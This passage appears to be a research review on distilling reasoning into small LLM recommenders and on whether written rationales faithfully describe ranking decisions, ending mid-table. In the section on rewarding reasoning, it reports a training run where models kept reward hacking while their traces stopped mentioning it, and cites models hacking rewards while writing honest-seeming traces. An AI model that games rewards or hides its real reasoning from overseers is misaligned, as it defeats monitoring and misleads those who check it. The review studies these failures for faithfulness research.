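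*Reasoning to Rank* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its system, R2Rank, writes a separate reasoning trace about each candidate, scores the candidate, and then sorts the candidates by score. The reward is the NDCG of the whole ranking. Adding an imitation stage, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, raised NDCG@10 by 2 to 11 points on four datasets. In STARec, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 21 points on films and 17 on CDs.

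In another system, imitation did most of the work. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter student called STAR, which is unrelated to STARec. Its teacher is a team of agents that plan, look up what similar people liked, check each other's work and rank the items. These are the averages on book recommendations, where the score is the mean share of right answers in the top one, three and five of 20:

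| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 66.2 |
| Student after imitation | 75.5 |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 78.4 |

Imitation alone raised this student's score nine points above its teacher's, and reinforcement learning added only three more. Filtering the training data probably explains much of this. The researchers kept a trace only if the teacher had ranked the right book first, so the student trained on nearly 8,000 correct answers and none of the teacher's mistakes. This filter, like a reward, gives the student information about what people chose. The reinforcement learning stage was also small, with 470 prompts, though the researchers picked ones on which the student sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

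The student's accuracy also depended on the content of the traces, beyond their fixed format and correct answers. When the researchers removed the checking agent from the teacher, the student's score fell from 78.4 to 71.9, although the filter still guaranteed correct answers. Removing the planning agent lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

These results fit what *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mainstream view, that imitation supplies basic reasoning behaviour and reinforcement learning refines it. But the same survey reports that imitation can make later reinforcement learning less effective in models that reason about images, and that some studies find it better to stop imitation early. In experiments on artificial tasks described in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning produced skills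 that carried over to unfamiliar problems if the model had first imitated simple component skills, but not if it had imitated whole traces. STARec's students imitate whole traces, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a student trained on films could also rank CDs.

### Did reinforcement learning add anything new?

Wu and colleagues describe the second stage as "success amplification", meaning that the student can already write good rankings after imitation, and reinforcement learning makes it write them more often. To test this, they took the 1.5-billion-parameter student after imitation only, had it write up to 50 rankings per person, and scored the best one. With enough attempts, the best ranking scored nearly as well as a single ranking from the fully trained student, and perhaps equally well.

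This is weak evidence, because picking the best ranking requires knowing the right answer. Shuffling the 20 films would give an average best NDCG@10 of 71 with ten attempts, 85 with 20 and 97 with 50. The fully trained student scored 75.2 on films with a single attempt. A high score for the best of 50 attempts can therefore reflect luck as easily as hidden ability.

A fairer test gives both models the same number of attempts, as Wu, Wang and colleagues did for STAR on Amazon products. With one attempt, the student scored 78.2 after imitation and 81.9 after reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts, the scores were 86.3 and 87.7, so the gap shrank from 3.7 points to 1.4. This fits the idea of amplification better, although the gap between any two models shrinks as their scores approach the maximum.

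### Twenty items and untested rationales

STARec's scores come from ranking one right item against 19 drawn at random, most of which are easy to rule out. Someone who owns four albums by one band may well have bought a fifth, and 19 CDs drawn at random from a sample of over 29,000 will rarely include another by that band. The right film also tends to be better known than the random ones, because people choose popular films more often. Sorting by popularity alone put the right film first for 20.5% of people, about four times the 5% expected by chance. A real service would have to choose among many popular films that suit Mara, and STARec has no results for that task.

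The order of the candidates can also affect the ranking. Zheng and colleagues moved the right item to different places in DeepSeek-R1's list of 20 candidates, and the model ranked it noticeably higher when it came first. STARec reads the whole list at once, as DeepSeek-R1 did in that test, whereas R2Rank avoids this effect by judging each candidate separately.

Wu and colleagues didn't train a version of STARec that ranks without writing a trace, so their results can't show how much the traces help. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison with R2Rank, and NDCG@10 fell by 2 to 14 points when they told the model to give only its decision during reinforcement learning. Writing a trace therefore improved R2Rank's rankings, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reasons in the trace determined those rankings.

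The STARec paper ends by saying that its traces "provide interpretable support for recommendation decisions", but its experiments all measure rankings and none tests this claim. They did not check whether changing a reason in a trace would change the order of the films, or whether the summaries matched what people said about their own taste.

The two-stage training makes this a serious omission. During imitation, the student learned to write about mood and theme as its teacher does. Reinforcement learning then changed its choices, so that it put the right film first for another fifth of the test users, while the KL term kept its wording close to what it had learned during imitation. The student could now be ranking films by release year or fame while still writing about mood.

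## Why a convincing rationale may not describe the decision

A student model can rank films by fame but explain its choices by mood, even if nothing went wrong in its training. This can happen because it learned to rank and to explain from different material. The mismatch can begin in the teacher's text, the loss, the reward or the ratings, and researchers have studied some of these sources much more closely than others.

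### What the teacher's trace leaves out

If the teacher's ranking depends on something its trace never mentions, the student has no text from which to learn to mention it. Researchers look for such omissions by asking a model a question, asking it again with a hint towards a particular answer, and picking out the cases where the model switched to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a trace that never mentions the hint leaves out a likely cause.

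Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. These omissions matter here because R3 and R2Rank used DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher, and STARec used a model trained on traces from the DeepSeek-R1 family.

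Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 685 billion parameters and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace openly relied on the hint. One type of hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, so Young left it out of this comparison. These are the results for the others:

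| Hint | Traces that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate of mentioning the hint was 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. The rate also depends heavily on how the traces are judged. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases before consulting other models, gave 82.6% overall and raised one Qwen model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both methods found many traces that left out the hint.

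The cues in a recommender, such as a film's fame, are more like a hint that gives a professor's opinion than one that reveals a stolen answer key. They are also usually helpful, and models may mention helpful hints less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this also holds for film recommendations, a teacher model could rely on fame and rarely mention it.

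A developer who sees only the teacher's final answers may miss more signs of the hint than one who also sees the traces. Young's simple keyword search found such signs in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120B, one of the teachers in Griot and colleagues' experiments, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked only for a choice of option, so some of this gap may reflect short answers.

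Young lists none of the 12 models as distilled, so these results don't show how often a distilled student would disclose a hint. Size predicted the scores poorly, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Some evidence suggests, though, that students reuse their teachers' sentences in new situations. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student before distillation give to each step in a distilled model's output. Some steps on unfamiliar problems were much more probable under the teacher, which suggests that the student learned them from it. Sentences about mood could carry over to new films in the same way, without the cue that had changed the teacher's ranking.

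A student trained on an incomplete teacher trace isn't necessarily unfaithful, because it may actually learn to rank by mood. Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, also caution that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. Omissions in the teacher's trace make a false rationale more likely, but whether the student produces one depends on its own training.

### A good ranking with somebody else's reasons

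The SFT loss scores a film's title and its rationale separately. The title part falls when the student gives the right title a higher probability, and the rationale part falls when the student writes what the teacher would write about that film. Neither part depends on how the student decided where to rank the film.

Suppose a student puts Mara's 20 candidates in order of popularity and ignores her ratings. It needs no viewing figures for this, because a language model has already read a great deal about famous films and much less about obscure ones. Five of its places might look like this, with invented viewing figures:

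| Place | Film | Viewers | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Interstellar* | 91,000 | Thoughtful science fiction about a father and the daughter he leaves behind. |
| 2 | *Ex Machina* | 48,000 | A quiet, enclosed story about a man and a machine that may have a mind. |
| 3 | *Gattaca* | 30,000 | Restrained science fiction that stays close to one man and his secret. |
| 4 | *Contact* | 27,000 | A patient film about a scientist who waits for a message from space. |
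| 20 | *Battleship* | 2,000 | Loud and built around sea battles, so a poor match for her taste. |

All five rationales describe the films fairly and fit Mara's preference summary. The ranking scores 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the teacher's. But this student would give the same list, probably with different reasons, to a viewer who loved *Transformers* and hated *Moon*. If *Battleship* became a hit, it would move up the list, and the student could justify the higher rank by writing that the film's hero learns responsibility.

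A student model may learn to choose only by popularity because that rule works fairly well, as STARec's film test showed. In practice, the model would more likely combine popularity with some information about the user's taste, so its rationales would be partly right.

Language models often take shortcuts like this. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on questions that require two linked facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" Models often go straight from the person to the city because the two names appear together in their training text. In one study, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed these direct links.

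Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, then compared its method with its explanation. Part of the network used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Its training text presumably contained many descriptions of carrying and none of the method its own network used. Similarly, a distilled recommender has plenty of text about mood to learn from, but none about how its own parameters rank films.

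Some evidence suggests that student models learn more than wording. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether a student learns to use the same parts of a trace as its teacher. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student 128 of the teacher's traces on mathematics and general knowledge, then measured how much attention certain parts of each network gave to every sentence. After distillation, the student gave more of its attention to the sentences that its teacher attended to heavily.

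This result is evidence against the idea that students learn only to imitate phrases. But the test covered one pair of models, and attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence changed the answer. The next section covers SCOTT, a method that changes the loss to discourage students from ignoring their reasons. The section also covers a related failure that *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) calls evidence bypass.

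### Wrong reasoning can be useful training text

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) deliberately gave student models false reasoning to test whether they need sound reasoning to learn good answers. If they do, a developer could treat a student's high score as evidence that its traces are sound.

The experiment used questions that a program could break into two steps, naming the type of question and then picking out the relevant passage. One question states that Morus Hasratyan worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and asks who else employed him then. The correct trace gives the question type as "during" and cites his work for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the false traces, the program chose a wrong type and a wrong passage, but the final answer in the training text was always right.

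The researchers trained two small students on three sets of questions. CoTemp asks about overlapping dates, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reasoning puzzles. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Questions | Student | No trace | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
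| MARCO | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on false traces outperformed those trained on correct ones in three of the six comparisons. A larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly higher on CoTemp with correct traces (82.0%) than with false ones (79.3%).

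The students' own traces were often wrong when their answers were right. For example, after training on false traces, the small Llama student correctly answered a question about Hasratyan, but its trace named the wrong relation and cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959. In one set of results on bAbI, the answer was right and the trace wrong for 71.5% of the questions, and both were right for 22.6%. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the students learned the layout of a trace and ignored its meaning.

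A statistical test on the students trained with false traces found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers. The paper concludes that the two are independent, but a test can miss a link that exists. The measure of trace correctness also looks doubtful on MARCO, where students trained on the wrong passages cited the right passage more often than students trained on the right ones.

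A bigger limitation is that most of these questions hardly needed a trace. In five of the six rows, the student trained without traces came within four points of the best result. The exception is Qwen on MARCO, where correct traces added 23 points and false ones added 17, so most of the benefit came from something other than correct reasoning.

In a second experiment, Bhambri and colleagues compared what helps students with what readers like. They recruited 100 people and split them into four groups, each of which saw one kind of text. The first group read DeepSeek-R1's long traces. Two others read summaries or explanations of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, and the last read the program's short, correct traces. Readers rated them from 1 to 5:

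| Text | Helped me understand why the model concluded this | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short, correct traces | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Readers liked the short, correct traces best and DeepSeek-R1's least, but the order was nearly reversed for student accuracy on CoTemp. The long traces produced the most accurate students in every case except Qwen3-8B, and the short, correct ones produced the least accurate.

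These ratings measure plausibility. Even the question labelled "faithfulness" covered only gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the facts provided. Bhambri and colleagues recommend separate training goals or modules for explanations that people will read. This would probably please both readers and developers who care about accuracy, but it would also separate the explanation further from the process that made the choice.

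Bhambri and colleagues summarise similar results from their group. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues trained models from scratch to solve mazes using the written steps of A*, a standard route-finding method. Accuracy held up when they paired mazes with the steps for different mazes. Valid traces were also only loosely linked to correct routes, even after reinforcement learning.

Developers can introduce false reasoning unintentionally. Griot and colleagues point out that a model used to shorten reasoning traces could drop a case or invent a number and still produce a well-formed training example, because the correct answer is added back at the end. The student model would then learn to imitate the error.

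*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a student model's medical reasoning before and after distillation and finds that its answers improved but the facts in individual steps became less reliable. Within a trace, the weaker steps were still worded more cautiously. But cautious wording did not increase in proportion to the overall fall in reliability, so a reader would get little warning of it.

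The content of a trace can still matter. Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned traces made their student models worse, even though every trace ended in the correct answer. But a developer can't tell from a student's score whether its reasoning is true, particularly on tasks it could have answered without reasoning.

### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

Developers who notice bad reasons may try to train them away. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that shows the danger of this. The run included a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward that the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

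According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with hacking rose by 26% during the run, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, the total rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46 while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80, so someone counting only the mentioned hacks would have thought the model was improving.

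This was a small run, separate from any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. Some of the fall could still be due to the model describing the same shortcuts in words that the count missed.

A recommender could learn to change its rationales without changing how it ranks. Suppose a student model sometimes writes "most people enjoyed this", and the developer penalises such rationales as lazy. The student can raise its reward by ranking films to better match the user's taste, or by keeping the popular films on top and writing about mood instead. Changing a sentence is usually easier than changing a ranking that already scores well. Rewards for readable or humanlike reasons also encourage the student to change its wording rather than its ranking.

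A milder pressure, such as a KL penalty, may be enough to make a trace misdescribe the decision. In experiments reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack the reward while writing traces about honestly solving the task. STARec's second stage also uses a KL penalty. Its weight is small, so the effect may be slight, but Wu and colleagues didn't test STARec for it.

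One remedy is to reward only the decision, not the reasoning. Google's comparison run suggests that this avoids making the trace worse, but the trace may still omit what influenced the decision. Young reports that when Yanda Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that increased a model's use of hints, its traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Nobody recorded Mara's reasons

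Mara's ratings don't include her reasons, so a teacher model's explanation of them is a guess. A developer has nothing to check that guess against, whereas the steps a teacher model writes for a mathematics problem can be checked against the rules of arithmetic.

With only five ratings, many guesses will fit. If each film is equally likely to have or lack a trait, such as a female lead, there are 32 equally likely patterns across five films, and two of them separate Mara's favourites from the films she marked down. A random trait therefore has a one in 16 chance of fitting her ratings. A teacher that considers 50 unrelated traits would find about three that fit perfectly by chance, and it could write a persuasive sentence about each.

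The format of the training text makes this worse. STARec requires a rationale for every film, including those in twelfth and thirteenth place, where the order may be close to arbitrary. If the teacher always supplies a reason, the student is never trained on an example stating that the ratings don't determine the order, so it learns to sound equally sure about the first and thirteenth films.

More ratings help rule out explanations that fit by chance. With 20 ratings, a random trait would fit perfectly only about once in 500,000 tries. But traits that often occur together in real films can remain hard to tell apart even after hundreds of ratings. People also rate inconsistently, so a developer can't reject every explanation that fails to match a few ratings.

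Not having Mara's real reasons mainly makes a rationale false about her, but it also makes it harder to ensure that the rationale describes how the student model decided. A developer who had the real reasons could at least notice that the student wrote about quietness for people who choose by length. Otherwise, a plausible guess passes every check, and training never corrects it.

### When the model needs its trace

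The case against written reasoning is easy to overstate, because models need it for some calculations. Language models have a fixed number of layers, and each layer does a limited amount of work on a token. As Pan and colleagues explain, this limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it writes anything. Writing down an intermediate result lets later tokens build on it. If a calculation is long enough, the model can't compute the answer without the trace, so the answer can't come first.

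In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when a model settles on its answer. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the numbers inside the network as it writes. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, and they asked another model whether the text of the unfinished trace had reached an answer.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often decode DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start of its reasoning, long before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the text reached the answer at a similar pace. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that the text improved as fast as the probe. The contrast between the two benchmarks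 was smaller for gpt-oss-120B, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

Expressions of doubt or sudden insight, such as "wait", appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the expected answer, though they didn't reliably occur at the same point as the change. This seems to conflict with Kim, Jung and colleagues' finding that small student models can pick up such phrases as a style that doesn't improve their accuracy. Both findings could be true, since the main evidence on doubt comes from two very large models.

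Boppana and colleagues also tested four of the students that DeepSeek trained on its 800,000 examples, including the one that later taught STARec. On MMLU, the probe for the smallest student (1.5 billion parameters) began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The probes for the students with 7 to 32 billion parameters also improved late, while the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start. A small student may therefore depend on its trace for questions that its teacher can answer from memory.

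That is encouraging for distilled recommenders, and it fits the drop in R2Rank's scores when Zheng and colleagues removed the traces. Ranking films is probably closer to recall than to answering hard science questions, but a small model may need to write down what it remembers about each film before it can compare them. Even then, an answer reached late in the trace shows that the writing mattered without showing which sentences did. The facts listed in the trace could help while its closing argument about mood plays no part.

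Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning traces can help spot bad behaviour even when they don't reflect the whole computation. Barez and colleagues consider an account that leaves out a shortcut "lossy, not false", and useful once someone has validated it. They consider an account actively misleading if it gives reasons that played no part in the decision.

Suppose a student weighs mood and fame about equally but mentions only mood in its rationale. The rationale would still help Mara predict what that student will recommend next. The student that sorts by fame alone could write the same rationale, but it wouldn't help her predict that student's recommendations. A reader can't tell from the text which student wrote it.

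### What a false rationale can cost

For Mara, the usual harm is a dull evening and some wasted effort. She might rate more quiet films to improve her recommendations, but the list would stay the same because the student never used her ratings. The harm grows if the shop has its own interests. A student rewarded for sales could favour expensive products and still explain its choices by the customer's taste, since those are the reasons in its training text.

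STARec's agent reads each person's gender. If a student model used gender to decide who sees romances and who sees thrillers, an auditor could read thousands of its rationales about mood and theme without finding any mention of gender, which would make the bias harder to suspect.

Distilled models can acquire such biases. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports stereotyped output on 10.50% of ordinary prompts for distilled models, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-trained ones. Toxic output rose only a little, and the distilled models leaked less private information in most tests. The experiments didn't involve recommendations, so they show that the bias can occur, but not how common it is in a film service.

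Developers who trust a rationale can also fix the wrong part of the system. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, then says in its written reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted that reasoning would look for a fault in detection and miss the one in classification. Similarly, a team building a recommender might spend months improving its descriptions of each film's mood when the student model was sorting films by fame.

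Many research papers treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, and it placed 217 in this group. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35. These counts are approximate because they come from one model's classification of excerpts. A doctor who reads a false reason for a diagnosis may apply it to the next patient, even if the first diagnosis was right.

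A false rationale can spread to later models. If a service saves its recommendations and trains the next student on the successful ones, an outcome filter will keep the popular film Mara enjoyed and, with it, the false rationale about mood. The new student then learns from thousands of such rationales, each paired with a correct choice that seems to confirm it.

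## Testing and strengthening the link between rationale and decision

A student that ranks films by mood can write the same sentence about *Ex Machina* as one that ranks them by fame, so the sentence alone doesn't show how the student ranked them. To test the link, an experimenter can change the evidence about Mara or the student's own text and see whether the ranking changes. Another test leaves both unchanged and checks whether the rationale helps a reader predict what the student will choose next.

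### Reversing Mara's ratings

To find out whether Mara's ratings affect her recommendations, the experimenter can reverse them:

1. The student ranks the 20 films using her real ratings.
2. The experimenter gives *Transformers* and *Armageddon* five stars and *Arrival*, *Moon* and *Her* two, and changes nothing else.
3. The student starts afresh and ranks the same 20 films.
4. The experimenter compares the two rankings film by film.

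The result depends on what the student goes by:

| Student ranks by | *Ex Machina* | *Gattaca* | *Battleship* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Release year | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Fame | Stays | Stays | Stays |

If reversing the ratings doesn't change the ranking, the ratings had little to do with it, and a rationale that appeals to Mara's taste misdescribes the student. A change is harder to interpret. *Ex Machina* falls whether the student ranks by mood or by year, so the experimenter has to look at films for which the two explanations predict different changes. The second ranking also has no NDCG score, because nobody knows what a viewer with the reversed ratings would watch next.

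Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, ran this test on personalised reward models, which read pairs of chat replies, with a record of which one the person chose, and then score new replies. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the replies. The swapped labels indicate the opposite taste, yet on average the models kept 85.95% of their originally correct predictions.

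The models did use the examples. On one dataset, a Qwen model's accuracy on its training data rose from 48% without them to 97% with them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on easier clues, such as which questions the person had asked before. A film recommender could similarly rely on the fact that Mara watches science fiction rather than on which of those films she liked.

Their remedy stores each comparison in the model's parameters:

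W_new = W + η v (k_c − k_r)ᵀ

W is a set of parameters, η is a step size, v is a direction associated with high reward, and k_c and k_r are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the model can't learn from the replies without also learning which one was preferred. The method raised accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best competing method.

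Models seem to follow a preference more readily when someone states it in words. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that inverting a preference written in a user's profile flipped 94.8% of responses. Those responses came from cases where the model had already been flattering the user's views, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. The result is still encouraging for preference summaries, which turn a list of choices into a statement.

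Researchers more often swap in another person's history. *APeB* (2026) did this for 500 shopping sessions. The shopper's own history helped the models substantially, but they did about as well with a stranger's history as with none. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that a stranger's history differs in subject as well as taste. A cook's purchases are little help in predicting a cyclist's, even for a model that ignores taste. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reduces this problem by choosing replacement records that match the originals in subject and length. Reversing the ratings avoids the problem because the titles stay the same.

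### Evidence bypass

Unlike those experiments, *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, published by Xu, Zhao and colleagues in November 2026, tested distilled students. It used questions about scientific papers, mainly from QASPER, a dataset of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing.

Suppose a paper reports an improvement of 4.2 points, and the question asks how large the improvement was. The researchers change 4.2 to 2.4, update every sentence that depends on it and ask again. A student that uses the paper should now answer 2.4. If it still answers 4.2, it has bypassed the evidence. The bypass rate is

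P(old answer on the changed paper | right answer on the original paper)

The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 30 billion. These are the results in per cent, including a repair described below:

| Training | Right, original paper | Right, changed paper | Bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
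| Filtered traces | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

On-policy distillation gave the best accuracy on the original papers but the worst result on every other measure. Imitating traces that had passed an answer check had the same effect to a lesser degree. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the original papers would therefore have picked the student model that relied least on the paper.

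Each bypass rate covers only the questions that student got right, so the rates refer to slightly different sets. Multiplying each rate by the student's accuracy converts it to a share of all questions. Before on-policy distillation, the student gave the right answer and kept that answer after the change on about 10% of all questions, compared with about 19% after distillation.

Further controls show that the student wasn't simply confused by edited text. Its accuracy rose almost as much on papers with the key passage paraphrased, and most of the gain remained when the researchers inserted irrelevant paragraphs. When they deleted the evidence, the student should have declined to answer, but it did so only 14.4% of the time after distillation, down from 22.0% before.

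Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly the untrained student favoured the original answer when it wasn't shown the paper. On-policy distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter where it was strongest. A film recommender might behave the same way with famous films, for which it already has a strong preference before it is given any ratings.

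The researchers prove that ordinary training can't rule this out when each question appears with only one document. For any student that reads the document, there could be another that ignores it but gives the same outputs on the training set, and therefore has the same loss. Mara's history likewise appears with only one chosen film, so a student could learn to produce that film without using her ratings.

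The pattern also appeared on a second dataset, PeerQA, and with a student of 1.7 billion parameters. But the test measures how answers respond to evidence, and the researchers say it doesn't verify the student's internal reasoning. A student could adjust its answers to every change in a paper and still give a false account of how it reached them.

### Training on pairs that disagree

The repair follows from the proof. Xu and colleagues trained the student on each question twice, with two versions of the paper that support different answers. A student that ignores the paper gives the same answer both times and can be right only once. They kept the on-policy loss for both versions and added a penalty:

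L_pair = Σ_b max(0, m − s(a_b | x_b) + s(a_other | x_b))

The sum runs over the two versions. x_b is the question with version b, a_b is the answer that version supports, and a_other is the answer the other version supports. s is the student's average log-probability per token of an answer, and m is a margin, set at 0.2. Suppose that, given the changed paper, the student's score is −1.0 for the new answer (2.4) and −0.6 for the old one (4.2). The penalty is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.6. It reaches zero only when the new answer's score is higher than the old one's by at least the margin.

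This cut bypass from 35.8% to 25.9%, still above the 20.1% measured before any distillation, and lowered accuracy on the original papers by half a point. The larger drawback is the work of preparing the data, since somebody has to check that each edited paper supports the new answer and no longer supports the old one.

Tests that left out parts of the method suggest that most of the benefit came from the paired papers and from training that favoured the right answer for each version. When the researchers added the changed papers to on-policy distillation without the penalty, bypass fell to 27.2%, but accuracy on changed papers was 38.5%, no better than before. The student repeated the old answer less often but had not learned to find the new one. When they trained it on the paired papers using only the answers, without distillation, it scored 42.0% on changed papers and had the lowest bypass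 of these variants, 25.3%.

Showing the teacher the exact passage that answered each question improved results further. The student, which never saw the passage marked, reached 60.6% on the original papers with a bypass rate of 14.8%. This method requires an annotation for every question, and none exists for Mara's choice of *Ex Machina*.

Paired training is also harder to arrange for preferences. An editor who changes 4.2 to 2.4 knows the new right answer, but reversing Mara's ratings doesn't reveal which film she would then choose. A developer could instead look for two real viewers who rated the same films differently and went on to choose different films.

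### Editing the summary

If a recommender uses a preference summary, changing the summary should change the recommendations. Mara could replace "quiet, thoughtful science fiction" with "loud action films" and see whether *Battleship* rises in her recommendations.

Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tried many such edits with an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote a summary from 50 of a person's film ratings, then scored 100 other films using only the summary and short descriptions. Half of the 100 films had a particular feature, such as a genre or a scene that upsets some viewers. The researchers added a sentence to the summary asking for more or less of that feature and ranked the films again. They measured how much this changed the chance that a film with the feature ranks above one without it. In a random order, that chance would be 50%.

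Asking for more of a feature raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. The effects were small but went in the intended direction for 89 of 94 features when the researchers asked for more, and for 76 when they asked for less. Rewriting the whole summary worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because rewriting removed statements that conflicted with the edit.

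A weak response doesn't prove that a model ignores its summary. Asking for fewer films in which the dog dies had almost no effect, probably because the model didn't know which films those were. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing fact to each film's description, the average effects grew to 13.0 and 16.8 points.

The ranking method matters too. The researchers also tested a system that ranks films by how similar their descriptions are in meaning to the summary. When they added a sentence to the summary saying that the person did not want a feature, films with that feature moved up, because the sentence made the summary more similar to their descriptions.

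### Cutting and altering the trace

The same kind of test works on the student's trace. The experimenter stops the student just before it writes the ranking and either cuts the trace short or changes "quiet" to "loud". The student then continues as though it had written the altered text itself. If *Battleship* rises, the trace influenced the ranking. Altering the rationale printed after a film's title would not test this, because the student has already ranked the film.

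If deleting a reason from the trace leaves the student's ranking unchanged, the ranking may not depend on the trace, or the trace may contain another sufficient reason. For example, if the experimenter deletes the remark about quietness but leaves the one about staying close to a single character, the second remark may be enough to keep *Ex Machina* in the same position.

A changed decision can also mislead, because cutting a trace removes its reasons but also gives the student fewer tokens in which to compute. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to intervene, compares complete reasoning with both truncated reasoning and neutral filler. If the filler works as well as the real text, the words weren't needed. *RFEval* (2026) requires that the altered reasoning affect the output, and that the output either keep to one line of argument or identify the step that made it change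 course. A trace that argues for *Gattaca* throughout but ends by choosing *Battleship* would fail.

These tests describe a model's average behaviour, but a reader usually wants to know about one particular trace. FaithCoT-Bench measures how well 11 methods identify individual unfaithful traces. Shen and colleagues collected the traces from four models, including two small open ones, and experts labelled them using signs visible in the text. The experts judged 185 (23%) of the 790 traces with a correct answer to be unfaithful.

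The methods' scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method catches most unfaithful traces and raises few false alarms. These are averages over the four models:

| Method | Logic | Common misconceptions | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31 | 35 | 25 | 37 |
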